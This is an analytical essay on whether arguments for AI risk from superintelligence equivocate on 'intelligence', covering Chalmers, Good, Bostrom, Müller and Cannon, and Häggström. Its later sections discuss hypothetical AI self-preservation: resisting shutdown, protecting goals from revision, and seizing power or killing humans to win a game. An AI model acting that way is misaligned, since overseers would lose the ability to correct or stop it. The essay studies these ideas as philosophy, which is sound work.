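# The equivocation objection to arguments for AI risk from superintelligence

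## The argument from superintelligence and the fallacy of equivocation

The equivocation objection criticizes a well-known argument that artificial intelligence (AI) endangers humanity. The argument runs as follows. People will build machines as intelligent as themselves. Those machines will design more intelligent machines, which will design better ones in turn, until there is a superintelligence, a system far more intelligent than any human. Humans will be unable to control it, and since a very intelligent system can have almost any goal, it may have goals whose pursuit would wipe them out. Critics who raise the objection hold that the word "intelligence", which appears at nearly every step, changes its meaning between steps, so the conclusion does not follow. The philosophers Müller and Cannon (2021) brought this charge against the argument as a whole in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*.

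### Equivocation and how to test for it

An argument is *valid* if its conclusion follows from its premises, meaning that one cannot accept the premises and deny the conclusion without contradiction. It is *sound* if it is valid and its premises are true. "All fish can sing; herrings are fish; so herrings can sing" is valid but not sound, because its first premise is false.

Equivocation is the use of one word in two senses within an argument, so that premises which seem to connect do not. The philosopher Stoneham (2003), in *On Equivocation*, has an example that a child could see through:

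1. Bats are mammals.
2. Bats have handles.
3. So, some mammals have handles.

We can test for equivocation by checking whether any single sense of the word makes all the premises true. If "bats" means the flying animals throughout, the premise about handles is false, and if it means sports equipment throughout, the premise about mammals is false. Either way, the argument is valid but has a false premise. Both premises are true only if "bats" means animals in one and sports equipment in the other, and then the conclusion does not follow because the premises no longer share a subject.

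The test needs one refinement. If "swim" replaces "have handles", there is again no sense of "bats" that makes both premises true (Stoneham assumes that the animals do not swim), but someone who argued that way would be wrong about bats rather than equivocating. On Stoneham's account, the argument about handles equivocates because the speaker has a good reason for each premise, but the reasons concern different things, and once she settles on one meaning of "bats" she has no reason for one of the premises. He concludes that equivocation is a flaw in the arguer's grounds for the premises, and that the argument may still be logically valid.

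Stoneham's harder case, which he adapts from the philosopher Nigel Warburton, is closer to the debate about AI. Someone argues that equality between all people is impossible, because people differ, and that socialism presupposes equality, so socialism is mistaken. "Equality" might mean that everyone ends up with the same, or that everyone deserves the same treatment. The wording alone does not show whether she is equivocating, so we have to ask why she believes each premise. If her evidence is that people differ in talent and temperament, it may well show that uniform outcomes are impossible, but it has little bearing on equal treatment. She then needs a separate reason to think that socialism requires uniform outcomes.

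"Intelligence" is much more like "equality", whose senses overlap, than like "bats", whose senses are unrelated. People switch between the senses of "intelligence" without noticing. So a critic who alleges equivocation has to show that the reasons given for one premise support it only in one sense of the word, and that the reasons given for another premise support it only in a different sense. A defender has to choose one sense and give reasons for every premise in that sense.

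### From human-level AI to superintelligence

In 1951 the mathematician Alan Turing described how computers might learn and improve. He concluded that thinking machines would probably soon surpass human abilities and at some stage take control (quoted in Muehlhauser 2012). The statistician I. J. Good gave a more specific account of how machines might surpass humans in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1966, though Chalmers and others date it to 1965). Good imagined a machine that far surpasses every human in every intellectual activity. Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so this machine could design better machines than people can, and those could design still better ones. Good called the result an "intelligence explosion". His essay opens by claiming that human survival depends on building such a machine early.

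The philosopher David Chalmers turned Good's paragraph into an argument with numbered premises, and philosophers have mostly argued about his version since. *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence* (2026) still calls it influential. Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, begins with three labels. AI is artificial intelligence at least as intelligent as an average human. AI+ is more intelligent than the most intelligent human. AI++, or superintelligence, is at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse. The argument then has three premises, each with a name:

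- *Equivalence:* before long there will be AI.
- *Extension:* once there is AI, there will soon be AI+.
- *Amplification:* once there is AI+, there will soon be AI++.

It follows that there will be AI++ before too long. By "before long" Chalmers means within centuries and by "soon" within decades, which is more cautious than the dates other writers have given. He also qualifies each premise with "absent defeaters", where a defeater is anything that stops systems from using their capacity to create more capable ones.

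He gives two arguments for the equivalence premise. The first is that the brain is a machine, so people will eventually be able to simulate one closely enough to reproduce its behaviour. The second is that evolution produced human-level intelligence without foresight, so people, who have foresight, should be able to produce it too. For the extension premise, he relies on the idea of an extendible method, one that its users can easily improve. Having babies produces human-level intelligence but is not extendible, because parents cannot easily improve the method to produce cleverer babies. Machine learning is extendible, because engineers can improve a learning algorithm and run it for longer.

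The amplification premise expresses Good's idea, and the argument for it proceeds step by step. Let AI₁ be the first AI+ system, AI₀ its creator, human or machine, and δ the difference in intelligence between them. One system counts as *significantly* more intelligent than another if it is ahead by at least δ. Suppose that whenever a system is significantly more intelligent than its creator, it can create something significantly more intelligent than anything its creator could create. AI₁ is δ ahead of AI₀, so it can create a system, AI₂, that is at least δ ahead of anything AI₀ could create. Since AI₀ created AI₁, AI₂ is at least δ ahead of AI₁. The same reasoning applies to AI₂ and each later system. Absent defeaters, each system creates what it can, so intelligence rises by at least δ at each step until it passes the threshold for AI++.

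For example, if the human designers score 100 on an invented scale of intelligence and their first AI+ scores 110, then δ is 10. If superintelligence begins at 1,000, reaching it takes 90 generations. Chalmers also allows δ to be a ratio. If each system is at least 1.1 times as intelligent as the last, 25 generations are enough.

Drew McDermott, a computer scientist, objected that the gains might shrink each time and so approach a ceiling. *The Singularity: A Reply* answers that δ is a fixed minimum, so if the gains kept shrinking, some system would be unable to produce a successor that is δ ahead, and the series would stop there. Whether that happens depends on what Chalmers calls a proportionality thesis, which says that an increase in intelligence brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. He regards this as the most crucial assumption in the argument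 and thinks that denying it may be an opponent's most promising move. The thesis might fail because intelligence has an upper limit, because returns diminish, or because more intelligent systems are not better designers. The third possibility depends on what "intelligence" means, since the thesis links it to one particular skill.

Chalmers recognised that his argument depends on what "intelligence" means. He notes that it requires that "there is such a thing as intelligence" and that intelligence "can be compared between systems", since otherwise talk of AI+ and AI++ would not make sense. He provisionally assumes a measure that gives every system an intelligence value, but adds that the choice of measure affects the result. Almost any measure on which the argument succeeds can be rescaled, perhaps logarithmically, into one on which it fails. He therefore allows only measures that fit our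 intuitive judgments of intelligence well enough for "AI++" to mean what readers take it to mean.

### From superintelligence to catastrophe

The argument so far does not address whether superintelligence would be dangerous. Chalmers lists both an end to disease and poverty and an end to the human race among the possible results of an intelligence explosion, and he does not try to settle whether the explosion would be good or bad. Those who argue that it would be catastrophic have to add two claims.

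I. J. Good wrote that the ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people need to make, provided that it was docile enough to tell them how to control it. Writers who expect this condition to fail usually argue that it is hard to control something more intelligent than oneself.

The other claim concerns goals. If a superintelligence were sure to be benevolent, losing control of it would not matter much, and might even be welcome. *Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) observes that the argument for risk therefore has to contradict a Kantian tradition on which greater rationality brings a better grasp of morality and a better ability to act on it. The philosopher Nick Bostrom named the opposing view, that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal, the orthogonality thesis. In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom (2012) writes that one can easily conceive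 of an AI whose only final goal is to count the grains of sand on Boracay, or to calculate the digits of pi forever.

Bostrom's thesis concerns what is logically possible, not what engineers are likely to build, and a machine that counts grains of sand sounds harmless. He therefore adds a second thesis, instrumental convergence, which holds that agents with very different final goals will tend to share some intermediate goals. An agent with almost any goal that reaches into the future has a reason to stay in existence and to prevent anyone from changing that goal. If humans stand in the way of either, the agent has a reason to act against them.

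Here is the whole chain, with the labels spelled out and each occurrence of the key word in italics.

1. There will be AI: machines at least as *intelligent* as an average human.
2. If there is AI, there will soon be AI+: machines more *intelligent* than the most *intelligent* human.
3. If there is AI+, there will soon be AI++: machines at least as far beyond the most *intelligent* human as that human is beyond a mouse. (The reason: an increase in *intelligence* brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design *intelligent* systems.)
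4. So there will be AI++.
5. Humans could not control AI++, because it is hard to control something more *intelligent* than oneself.
6. More or less any level of *intelligence* can go with more or less any final goal.
7. So there may be an AI++ that humans cannot control and whose goals are fatal to them.

The labels "AI+" and "AI++" hide the word "intelligence", so it is useful to spell them out. The equivalence, extension and amplification premises put machines on a single scale with people and mice. The proportionality thesis uses the word twice, for a quality of the designer and for a quality of what it designs. In the claim about control, intelligence is an advantage over people trying to control a machine. The orthogonality thesis is the only one of these where the author defines the word. Bostrom uses it to mean skill at prediction, planning and choosing means to ends. One quality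 may fit all these uses, but using the same word for each doesn't show that it does. Müller and Cannon deny that one quality can fit both the claim about control and the claim about goals.

Anthony Barrett and Seth Baum, and separately Kaj Sotala, describe many paths to AI catastrophe rather than a single chain, so if one path fails, the others are unaffected. A charge of equivocation against the chain above would not apply to a path that does not involve an intelligence explosion.

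### Undefined, empty or shifting

People who distrust the word "intelligence" in this argument may have any of three complaints in mind, and only one of them is equivocation.

The mildest complaint is that nobody has defined "intelligence". In an article about a talk by Chalmers, published on the website of the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, the philosopher Massimo Pigliucci complained that the speaker had "consistently refused to define" AI, AI+ and AI++. Chalmers does define all three in the published paper, but only by comparison with human intelligence, and he stipulates little about intelligence itself except that it is to be measured by behaviour alone. The complaint is fair, and a missing definition makes a shift in meaning harder to spot. But leaving a term undefined is not a fallacy, since people reasoned validly about gold for thousands of years before anyone could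 say what it was.

A more radical objection is that the word "intelligence" doesn't refer to anything. People who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others, and psychologists summarise this pattern in a statistical factor called *g*. Many researchers take *g* to be general intelligence, but others, including the statistician Cosma Shalizi, regard it as a statistical artefact. Even if *g* is real in humans, it may mean nothing when applied to a machine. If the sceptics are right, the premises about AI+ are like claims about phlogiston, the substance that chemists once believed burning things gave off, so arguments that rely on them can be valid but not sound. Thorstad (2024), in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, considers these doubts well taken but controversial. He grants the concept for the sake of argument and attacks the assumptions about growth instead.

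The equivocation objection is compatible with intelligence being real and having one or more good definitions. The critic alleges that each premise is plausible in some sense of "intelligence", but that the premises don't all use the same sense. Müller and Cannon go as far as to say that the claim about control and the claim about goals are both true, each under its own reading, and that the mistake is to combine them. Both senses must also occur within one argument. Eden (2016), in *The Singularity Controversy*, found that "singularity" sometimes refers to the rise of superintelligent machines and sometimes to humans enhancing themselves, and that journalists mix the two up. This ambiguity leads people to talk past one another, but it is equivocation only when a single argument relies on both meanings.

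Chalmers has answered critics of his notion of intelligence roughly as Stoneham's account requires. Some commentators objected that intelligence is more than information-processing, and one of them said that it also involves understanding. Chalmers invited them to replace "intelligence" with "understanding" throughout the argument. He argued that emulation and evolution still give reason to expect machines with human-level understanding, and that extendible methods give reason to expect machines with more. In support of the amplification premise, he said that systems with greater understanding will be able to create systems with still greater understanding. The substitution keeps one sense throughout, so the argument stays valid. But this last claim is the proportionality thesis restated for understanding, and whatever made the thesis plausible for intelligence has to be shown again for understanding.

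## How "intelligence" shifts meaning inside the explosion argument

### Better at what?

Good bases his argument for an intelligence explosion on the idea of an ultraintelligent machine, which by definition can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Because designing machines is one of those activities, he concludes that it "could design even better machines".

Good's definition covers every intellectual activity, and his next clause picks out one of them, the design of machines. He then says that the new machines would be "better", but not what they would be better at. If he means better at whatever a machine is for, a brilliant mechanical designer might produce superb looms, and the process would end there, because looms don't design anything. If he means better at designing machines, the process continues, but it produces only ever better designers, which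 may know no more about medicine or politics than we do. To leave human intelligence far behind, the new machines have to be better at intellectual activities in general, and it isn't obvious that a superhuman designer of machines could make them.

On a charitable reading, the passage contains no shift. Since the definition covers every intellectual activity, it covers designing ultraintelligent machines. People designed the first ultraintelligent machine, and it surpasses them at this task, so it can design one that is better than itself, in the broad sense of "better". Good's definition stipulates this step, so his argument applies only to machines that meet the definition. A machine that beats everyone at chemistry, chess and translation but is a mediocre designer of AI is not ultraintelligent in his sense, so his argument gives no reason to expect anything of it. Equivocation becomes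 a danger when someone argues that we should expect a machine with generally impressive abilities and then treats it as though it met Good's definition.

The same question arises for the key step in Chalmers's amplification premise, the claim that a system significantly more intelligent than its creator can create one more intelligent still. "More intelligent" describes both the designer and the system it designs. The designer must be better than its creator at designing AI, since a system ahead only in music and law would be no better placed to build a successor. The successor must be better at it too, because it is the next designer. Yet the last system in the series has to be AI++, or superintelligence, which readers don't picture as merely very good at designing AI.

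Chalmers adds the qualification "or increases of a certain sort" when he states the proportionality thesis, so the relevant increases need not be in overall intelligence. He also says that the series could in principle begin with a system far below human level, as long as it could improve itself or design better systems. If so, the capacity to design and improve AI drives the explosion, and general intelligence matters to the early steps only to the extent that it provides that capacity.

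### From broad ability to skill at designing AI

The economist Robin Hanson criticized the explosion argument with a parody. In "The Betterness Explosion" (2011), a post on the blog Overcoming Bias, he imagines that somebody discovers a grand theory of betterness. The discoverer uses it to make himself better, which helps him improve the theory. After a few rounds he can improve anything, including his jokes and his army, and could conquer the world. Nobody worries about this scenario. "Better" sums up many things that people want, and there is little reason to think that one discoverable thing lies behind them all. Hanson suspects that "intelligence" is a similar summary, an average of how well a system does over many mental tasks.

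Hanson's parody shows where an equivocation could occur, though he does not accuse anyone of equivocating. People who argue that machines will overtake us usually point to one task after another, so that "more intelligent" means better on average. When they then argue that a machine will make itself more intelligent, they treat intelligence as a single thing that a clever enough designer can increase. In a passage from *The Age of Em*, reprinted in Muehlhauser's *Hanson on intelligence explosion, from Age of Em* (2016), Hanson describes the scenario he doubts, in which a small team finds one big innovation in its AI's architecture that lets the team and the AI quickly find more. *Critique of Superintelligence Part 1* finds a similar pair of senses in Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, where intelligence is in some places the whole range of human cognitive abilities and in others a quantity on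 one dimension. The essay objects that human abilities sometimes support one another, sometimes are unrelated, and sometimes interfere with one another.

One commenter under Hanson's post called the comparison a straw man. He argued that "a theory of betterness" is an empty phrase because nothing makes both a cup of tea and a car better. But there could well be mechanisms that support all kinds of intelligent behaviour, he said, and improving those would improve performance on all of them. Hanson, as the commenter quotes him, maintained that theories of betterness can exist but are "unlikely to add great power". Astral Codex Ten's *We're Not Platonists, We've Just Learned The Bitter Lesson* defends the ordinary, fuzzy concept of intelligence by comparing it to strength. Some people are stronger than others, even though nobody can say exactly how to weigh arms against legs, because training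 and steroids build up all the muscles together. Mental abilities are correlated in much the same way.

I think the comparison with strength answers the complaint that "intelligence" is too vague to use, but it doesn't support the step from designer to design. A champion weightlifter is strong all over, but that doesn't make him good at making other people strong, which is a job for coaches and pharmacologists. The explosion argument assumes that skill at designing AI rises with other abilities, and the usefulness of the general concept is no evidence for that. The human pattern of abilities rising together also may not hold for AI. According to *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* (2026), an AI system can combine superhuman insight with errors that few humans would make, and any reduction of general intelligence to a single linear quantity is arbitrary. If one system is better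 at designing AI and another is better at most other things, there may then be no fact about which is more intelligent.

Magnus Vinding (2017), in *Response to a Conversation on “Intelligence”*, separates three things: IQ, cognitive abilities, and the ability to achieve goals in general. He accepts that differences in IQ matter in many contexts, and he agrees that the mathematician John von Neumann accomplished far more than anyone could with an average brain. But IQ captures only some of our cognitive abilities, he says, and those abilities are only some of what enables us to achieve our goals. (Whether an ability to achieve goals amounts to power is a further question. Patel (2026), in *The mistake of conflating intelligence and power*, remarks that if intelligence were the ability to achieve one's goals across many domains, Stalin would have been the most intelligent person who ever lived.)

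Vinding applies this to AI design in *When Machines Improve Machines*, an excerpt from his book *Reflections on Intelligence*. He responds to Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon's description of what happens once programmers build an AI with a "better-than-human capacity for AI design", arguing that the change would be less radical than it sounds. People already advance technology by working with tools, including software that computes far better than any human, and a company such as Intel is already a team of humans and computers that improves its own tools. Since the whole economy contributes to this work, Vinding thinks that whether intelligence can explode is really a question of whether the economy can. He grants that economic growth has accelerated sharply in the past, but recent trends in economic and hardware growth make him doubt that it will explode. *The intelligence explosion revisited*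 (Jebari and Lundborg, 2018) makes a similar distinction between intelligence, the cognitive capacity of an individual, and "techne", a more general ability to solve problems with the help of such things as technological artefacts.

This exposes a gap in Good's definition, which compares the machine with "any man however clever". No single person will build the first ultraintelligent machine. If a firm of several thousand people builds it, the machine could be a better designer than each of them but a worse one than the firm, in which case it might not be able to design something better than itself. Chalmers's argument has the same gap. AI+ is more intelligent than the most intelligent human, but the amplification step needs a system more intelligent than its creator, which may be a whole industry.

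The best reply is that software can be copied. A system that matches one good engineer can become ten thousand good engineers working very fast. Chalmers makes a similar point in answer to McDermott, who doubted that AI++ was possible. Even if algorithms are near their limits, Chalmers says, a being that did in one second what hundreds of geniuses did in five years on the Manhattan Project would be many levels beyond us. This seems right, but it uses "intelligence" in a different sense. In his original paper, Chalmers assumed that more speed alone does not count as more intelligence. He has since agreed that the line between the two is hard to draw, and is content to stipulate what counts as an increase in intelligence. That is fine as long as anyone who relies on copies and speed counts them as intelligence throughout the argument.

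Here is how three of the claims fare when "intelligence" keeps one of the two main senses throughout:

| Claim | Broad cognitive ability | Skill at designing AI |
|---|---|---|
| Machines will be more intelligent than any human | Plausible, if emulation and extendible methods work as Chalmers expects | Needs its own evidence, since a broadly able machine could lag here |
| A more intelligent system can create one more intelligent still | Doubtful, unless the broad ability includes skill at designing AI | More plausible, though returns may diminish |
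| The last system is far beyond us in the ways people care about | True by definition | Doubtful, unless other abilities rise with this one |

Every column leaves room for doubt. The right-hand column gives a defender the most natural case for the middle claim, but the defender must then show that other abilities follow. Chalmers takes this approach when he restates the argument without the word "intelligence".

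### From skill at a task to skill at raising that skill

The computer scientist Toby Walsh draws a different distinction in *The Singularity May Never Be Near* (2017). He argues that believers in the explosion confuse the intelligence to do a task with the capability to improve one's intelligence at that task, which he calls "meta-intelligence". His main illustration is machine learning. A program that learns to understand texts gets better at it by running a learning algorithm, but it doesn't follow that the program can improve the algorithm. Chalmers had counted machine learning as an extendible method, and Walsh answered that progress on learning algorithms had been neither especially fast nor easy. That judgment may now be out of date, but his distinction doesn't depend on it.

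The distinction applies even to systems whose task *is* designing AI. Imagine a program that writes excellent chess programs but might be unable to write a program that writes better chess programs than it does. A series of this kind would consist of one designer and many chess programs. For the explosion to happen, each system has to be good at making systems that are better than itself *at making systems*. Awret (2012), in *Introduction*, reports that Igor Aleksander, one of the commentators on Chalmers's paper, saw this as the difficulty and held that it is much harder than Chalmers imagines to design AI that can design machines as well as itself. Aleksander's objection is that the amplification premise is false or at least unsupported, which is a different charge from equivocation. But the premise looks easier to satisfy than it is partly because "a more intelligent system" sounds as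 if it has a single meaning.

| Claim | Skill at tasks | Skill at raising that skill |
|---|---|---|
| Machines will surpass humans | Plausible, and true already of many tasks | Doing the tasks well is little evidence for it |
| Each system can make a better one | Doubtful, because a system can do a task well without being able to improve at it | Plausible, if the gains do not shrink |

Good's definition also avoids Walsh's objection. Improving learning algorithms is an intellectual activity, so a machine that far surpasses people at all intellectual activities far surpasses them at this. Good has not confused the two skills, since he requires both. One can still doubt that such a machine will ever exist, and the evidence that it will has to include evidence about meta-intelligence in particular, not just a long list of tasks at which machines beat people.

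Chalmers's emulation argument supplies some evidence of this kind. A close simulation of a machine learning researcher's brain would have her ability to improve learning algorithms, so human-level meta-intelligence in machines is possible if emulation is. But the argument depends on whose brain is simulated, because Chalmers's threshold for AI is the *average* human, who can't improve a learning algorithm at all. It is harder to argue that machines could exceed human-level meta-intelligence, because an extendible method might keep raising a system's performance at tasks without increasing its ability to improve itself.

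### From understanding to mere behaviour

The philosopher John Searle objected to the word "intelligence" on different grounds. In *What Your Computer Can't Know* (2014), a review that covers Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, he distinguishes between intelligence that something has in its own right and intelligence that it has only because observers treat it as intelligent. People have the first kind. A pocket calculator adds and subtracts only in the sense that we interpret what it does as arithmetic. Searle argues that the same is true of all computers, however impressive, and that they have no intelligence, motives or agency of their own. The view goes back to a thought experiment he published in 1980, in which a man who knows no Chinese gives perfect answers to questions in Chinese by following rules for manipulating the symbols, without understanding any of the answers.

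If Searle is right, someone might equivocate by first accepting that machines will be intelligent because they behave as an intelligent person would, and then picturing the superintelligence at the end of the series as something that understands its situation and wants things. The behaviour would not be good evidence of intelligence in this second sense.

| Claim | Real understanding | Intelligent behaviour |
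|---|---|---|
| There will be AI | False for computers, on Searle's view | Plausible |
| A more intelligent system can create one more intelligent still | Unclear | As plausible as it is for skill at designing AI |
| A superintelligence would have real motives and a grasp of its situation | Plausible | Doubtful, on Searle's view |

Chalmers had dealt with this objection four years before the review, in a 2010 paper that considers earlier arguments by Searle and Ned Block that a perfect emulation of a brain might lack a mind. Chalmers thinks they are wrong, but to avoid the dispute he stipulates that intelligence is measured wholly by behaviour, meaning the physical outputs a system produces and is disposed to produce. Systems with apparently superintelligent outputs would transform the world, he says, whether or not they were "truly conscious or intelligent". Muehlhauser and Salamon (2012)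 set a similar standard, requiring only that a program improve itself until it vastly outperforms humans.

The stipulation seems to me to work for the explosion itself. If one system prints out the design of a better system, the design is equally good whether or not the first system understood it. Searle more or less allows this, since he grants that appropriate behaviour is enough for many purposes. He insists on consciousness because he is thinking about a malicious superintelligence, whose malice, he says, would have to be real. He is therefore objecting to a conclusion about goals that some people draw from the explosion.

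But the stipulation doesn't address the other two shifts. It defines intelligence by outputs without specifying which outputs count. A system may produce excellent chemistry but poor AI designs, and a purely behavioural measure can rank it high or low depending on the weight it gives each.

### Does any sense of the word work?

Chalmers's invitation to replace "intelligence" with "understanding" throughout the argument was a reply to three commentators who thought his notion of intelligence left something out. According to Awret, the neuroscientist Susan Greenfield held that the brain is non-computational and that consciousness is crucial for understanding and "wisdom". Francis Heylighen held that the brain does more than process symbols and is inseparable from its immediate environment. The psychiatrist Chris Nunn thought that intelligence is hard to define because information depends on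 context. Chalmers takes the missing ingredients to be understanding, embodiment and culture. He says that embodiment and culture can simply be built in, by giving the AI a robotic body and the company of other intelligent systems, or by simulating a brain's surroundings along with the brain.

Putting "understanding" in every premise keeps the argument valid, but whether the premises stay plausible depends on what understanding is. If it means behaving in certain ways, such as giving good explanations and applying them to new cases, little changes. Greenfield, however, connects understanding with consciousness, and in that sense even the first premise is doubtful. A brain emulation behaves like the original, but Searle denies that it would understand anything. Chalmers answers that a system which duplicates our internal computational structure as well as our outputs will duplicate our minds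 too, but the behavioural stipulation was meant to avoid this dispute. He therefore can't rely on both replies at once, and a defender who accepts the substitution must also defend a contested theory of mind.

The amplification premise, which now has to hold for understanding, is weakened more. Good's point about design may be a reason to expect the new machines to perform better, but it is not yet a reason to expect them to understand more, in a sense of "understand" that goes beyond performance. Chalmers's own evolutionary argument for AI is also in tension with the idea that a creator's understanding produces understanding in what it creates, because evolution produced human understanding without having any. None of this shows that the proportionality thesis is false for understanding, but Chalmers does not defend it separately for that case.

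Another commentator, Selmer Bringsjord, identified levels of intelligence with computational classes, which are defined by the problems a machine can solve given unlimited time and memory. Machines that could solve problems no ordinary computer can solve would belong to a higher class than ordinary computers. Bringsjord argued that a system in the lower class can never create one in the higher class, so ordinary AI will never lead to AI++. If he is right, replacing "intelligence" with "computational class" gives a valid argument with a false premise. Chalmers disputes the claim about creation, because a computer that could manipulate physical processes around it might assemble a machine more powerful than itself. His main reply is that nobody means computational class by "intelligence", since mice, apes, ordinary people and Einstein may all belong to the same class. I think Chalmers wins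 the exchange. Still, it shows that the argument does not work for every sense of "intelligence", so each one needs checking.

Chalmers's reply to the philosopher Daniel Dennett has a related problem. Dennett said that any measure of intelligence devised by humans would be so anthropocentric that it would distort what it was supposed to measure. Chalmers answered that such a measure would at least capture something we care about, so the conclusion would still matter. He is right about the conclusion, but the amplification premise needs a measure that predicts which systems can build better ones, and a measure chosen because it captures what people care about may predict this poorly.

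Chalmers gives the clearest example of an argument that uses its key term in one sense throughout and still fails to convince. During a discussion at Berkeley, a teacher in the audience suggested that what holds for designing machines might hold for teaching people, and Chalmers developed this into a parody of Good's argument. The parody defines a superteacher as someone we teach to surpass every existing teacher at every teaching activity. Teaching teachers is a teaching activity, so a superteacher could teach even better teachers, and there would "unquestionably be a 'teaching explosion'". "Teaching" means the same thing in every line, yet hardly anyone will expect the explosion. Chalmers gives two reasons to doubt it. We may be unable to train a superteacher in the first place, and a teacher who is 10% better than another may not produce pupils who are 10% better at teaching, since the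 limits of the human brain may bring diminishing returns. He allows that AI design may differ from teaching in these respects.

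## Whether the claims about control and about goals use the same "intelligence"

Even if the explosion argument works, the case for catastrophe still needs the claims about control and about goals. Müller and Cannon deny that anyone has managed to combine these two claims into a sound argument. They reduce the case for existential risk, by which they mean a risk of human extinction, to two premises and a conclusion:

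1. Superintelligent AI is a realistic prospect, and it would be out of human control.
2. Any level of intelligence can go with any goals.
3. So superintelligent AI poses an existential risk.

They call the first premise the singularity claim. The second is Bostrom's orthogonality thesis without his qualification "more or less".

### Two definitions of intelligence

Müller and Cannon draw their evidence from Bostrom's definitions. In *Superintelligence*, he defines a superintelligence as any intellect that greatly exceeds human cognitive performance "in virtually all domains of interest". They take this to mean more of the kind of intelligence humans have, and call it *general intelligence*. The orthogonality thesis, however, relies on Bostrom's narrower sense of intelligence, skill at choosing means to ends, which they call *instrumental intelligence*. Bostrom remarks that an intelligent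 search for the best plan can serve any goal.

Decision theorists use much the same notion. They give an agent a utility function, which assigns a number to each possible outcome, and call the agent rational if it chooses the action with the highest expected utility. AI researchers have mostly designed systems this way, and Legg and Hutter's definition of machine intelligence fits this approach too. The designer supplies the utility function, and the system does not revise it, however good it becomes at achieving high utility.

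If each premise keeps the sense in which it is plausible, the argument becomes:

1. AI with *general* superintelligence is a realistic prospect, and it would be out of human control.
2. Any level of *instrumental* intelligence can go with any goals.
3. So AI that is superintelligent in both senses poses an existential risk.

This is invalid for the same reason as the argument that some mammals have handles. One might reply that the second premise still covers the system in the first, because general intelligence includes instrumental intelligence. Müller and Cannon answer that it covers only the instrumental part of that system's intelligence. *Orthogonality*, on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, takes the other side of the debate and illustrates the thesis by noting that good drivers can steer to different destinations. That is a good comparison if intelligence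 is like steering. But if being a good traveller also includes working out which places are worth visiting, skill at travelling may rule out some destinations even though skill at steering rules out none.

Müller and Cannon try to repair the argument by using each sense in turn for both premises.

### If intelligence includes reflecting on goals

If both premises use general intelligence, the orthogonality thesis becomes a claim about systems that surpass people at nearly everything, including thinking about what to pursue. Müller and Cannon do not find this credible. A child whose parents raised her to care only about counting grains of sand could grow up, think about it and stop, and a system with far greater cognitive abilities should be able to do the same. They reject four possible replies: that intelligent agents cannot reflect on their goals, that they would not, that they would reflect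 but never revise their goals, and that they would revise them but not act on the revision. Their reason is that people sometimes reflect on their goals, revise them and act accordingly.

This fact about people shows that intelligence is compatible with giving up a bad goal. The orthogonality thesis requires only that intelligence also be compatible with keeping one, and human history shows that it is. In an online exchange with the two philosophers after the paper came out, one reader pointed to Hitler and the mathematician Andrew Wiles, who both had general intelligence and stuck to very different goals for years.

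In *Is superintelligence necessarily moral?*, the philosopher Leonard Dung (2024) raises the more basic objection that critics of this kind misread the thesis. It concerns intelligence and *final goals*, the things an agent wants for their own sake, not intelligence and moral reasoning. A superintelligence might judge better than anyone what it ought to do, and write superb papers on ethics, without caring about any of it. On his view, it could probably reconsider its goals but might have no motive to change them. In a short summary of the paper, Dung compares the superintelligence to a football player whose goal is that his team wins. Losing that goal would make his team less likely to win, since he might then join the opposing side.

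But people do seem to change their final goals. Dung suggests that our real final goals may be basic drives, such as those for food and oxygen, which nobody gives up after reflection. This is doubtful, because hunger strikers override the drive for food on moral grounds. He also suggests that the process that gives AI systems their goals may be independent of their reasoning, while in humans it may not be. This explanation is more promising, but it turns the thesis into a claim about how engineers build AI, which needs evidence.

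### If intelligence is only skill at finding means

The other repair uses instrumental intelligence in both premises. The orthogonality thesis is then safe, and the question is whether a system with only instrumental intelligence could escape human control. Müller and Cannon point out that game-playing programs such as AlphaGo and AlphaZero are already superhuman at finding good means to a given end, yet threaten nobody. A chess program has no information about anything beyond its 64 squares, so it is unclear how it could take the rest of the world into account.

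The AI researcher Steve Omohundro imagines a computer with the goal of maximising its chess performance. After improving itself, it works out that it would play better with more computing power, a secure supply of electricity and a guarantee of its own survival. It might then conclude that the safest course is to kill everybody. Müller and Cannon reply that this machine has stepped outside the game to consider what else is relevant, and they regard this ability to move between narrower and wider views of a problem as a mark of general intelligence. They compare a foot soldier, who looks for good ways to carry out an order, with a general, who has to keep working out what the problem is and may give up a battle to win the war. They ask why a machine that can think like the general would not also question whether its own goals are any good.

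Müller and Cannon imagine AlphaGo+++, a vastly improved Go program, and list fourteen thoughts. Defenders of the standard argument suppose that four of them are accessible to the program: that a bribe would make its opponent lose, that it can't win if someone turns it off, that dominating the world would help it win, and that killing all humans would help too. The other ten are supposedly not accessible, including the thoughts that a win by superior play is more honourable than a win by bribery, that stabbing someone hurts them and is therefore to be avoided, and that some things matter more than winning at Go. Müller and Cannon find the line between the two groups arbitrary.

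Yet their own example suggests a line between thinking broadly about means and questioning the end. The general sacrifices a battle to win the war, and nothing in the story has her wonder whether the war is worth winning. A Go program could likewise look far beyond the board for ways to win, because doing so brings more wins, while wondering whether Go matters does not. So a system might consider a wider range of means without any pressure to question its goal.

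Whether a system that looks for means so widely would try to seize power is a separate question. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) argues that none of the leading defences of Bostrom's instrumental convergence thesis establishes a version strong enough to support fears of power-seeking AI. If that is right, Omohundro's claim about the chess computer is poorly supported, but the problem is a lack of evidence for a premise, not a change in the meaning of "intelligence".

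### Judging new goals by old ones

The most detailed reply to Müller and Cannon's paper is *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, by the mathematician Olle Häggström (2021). He holds that both premises need only instrumental intelligence, and he goes through the four options that Müller and Cannon rejected. He agrees with them that a superintelligence could reflect on its goals, since by definition it can do whatever human minds can do, and that it would act on any revised goals, since a system's goals just are what it acts to achieve. He leaves open whether it would often reflect on its final goals, because that may depend on its design. He disagrees with them about whether it would revise those goals.

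Suppose a superintelligence wants only to maximise the number of paperclips, and something prompts it to ask whether it should preserve ecosystems instead. It needs a standard for comparing the two goals, and since its goal has not changed yet, it compares them by how many paperclips each would lead to. Keeping the paperclip goal almost always leads to more. This is the reasoning behind what Omohundro and Bostrom call goal integrity, the tendency of an agent to protect its final goals from change.

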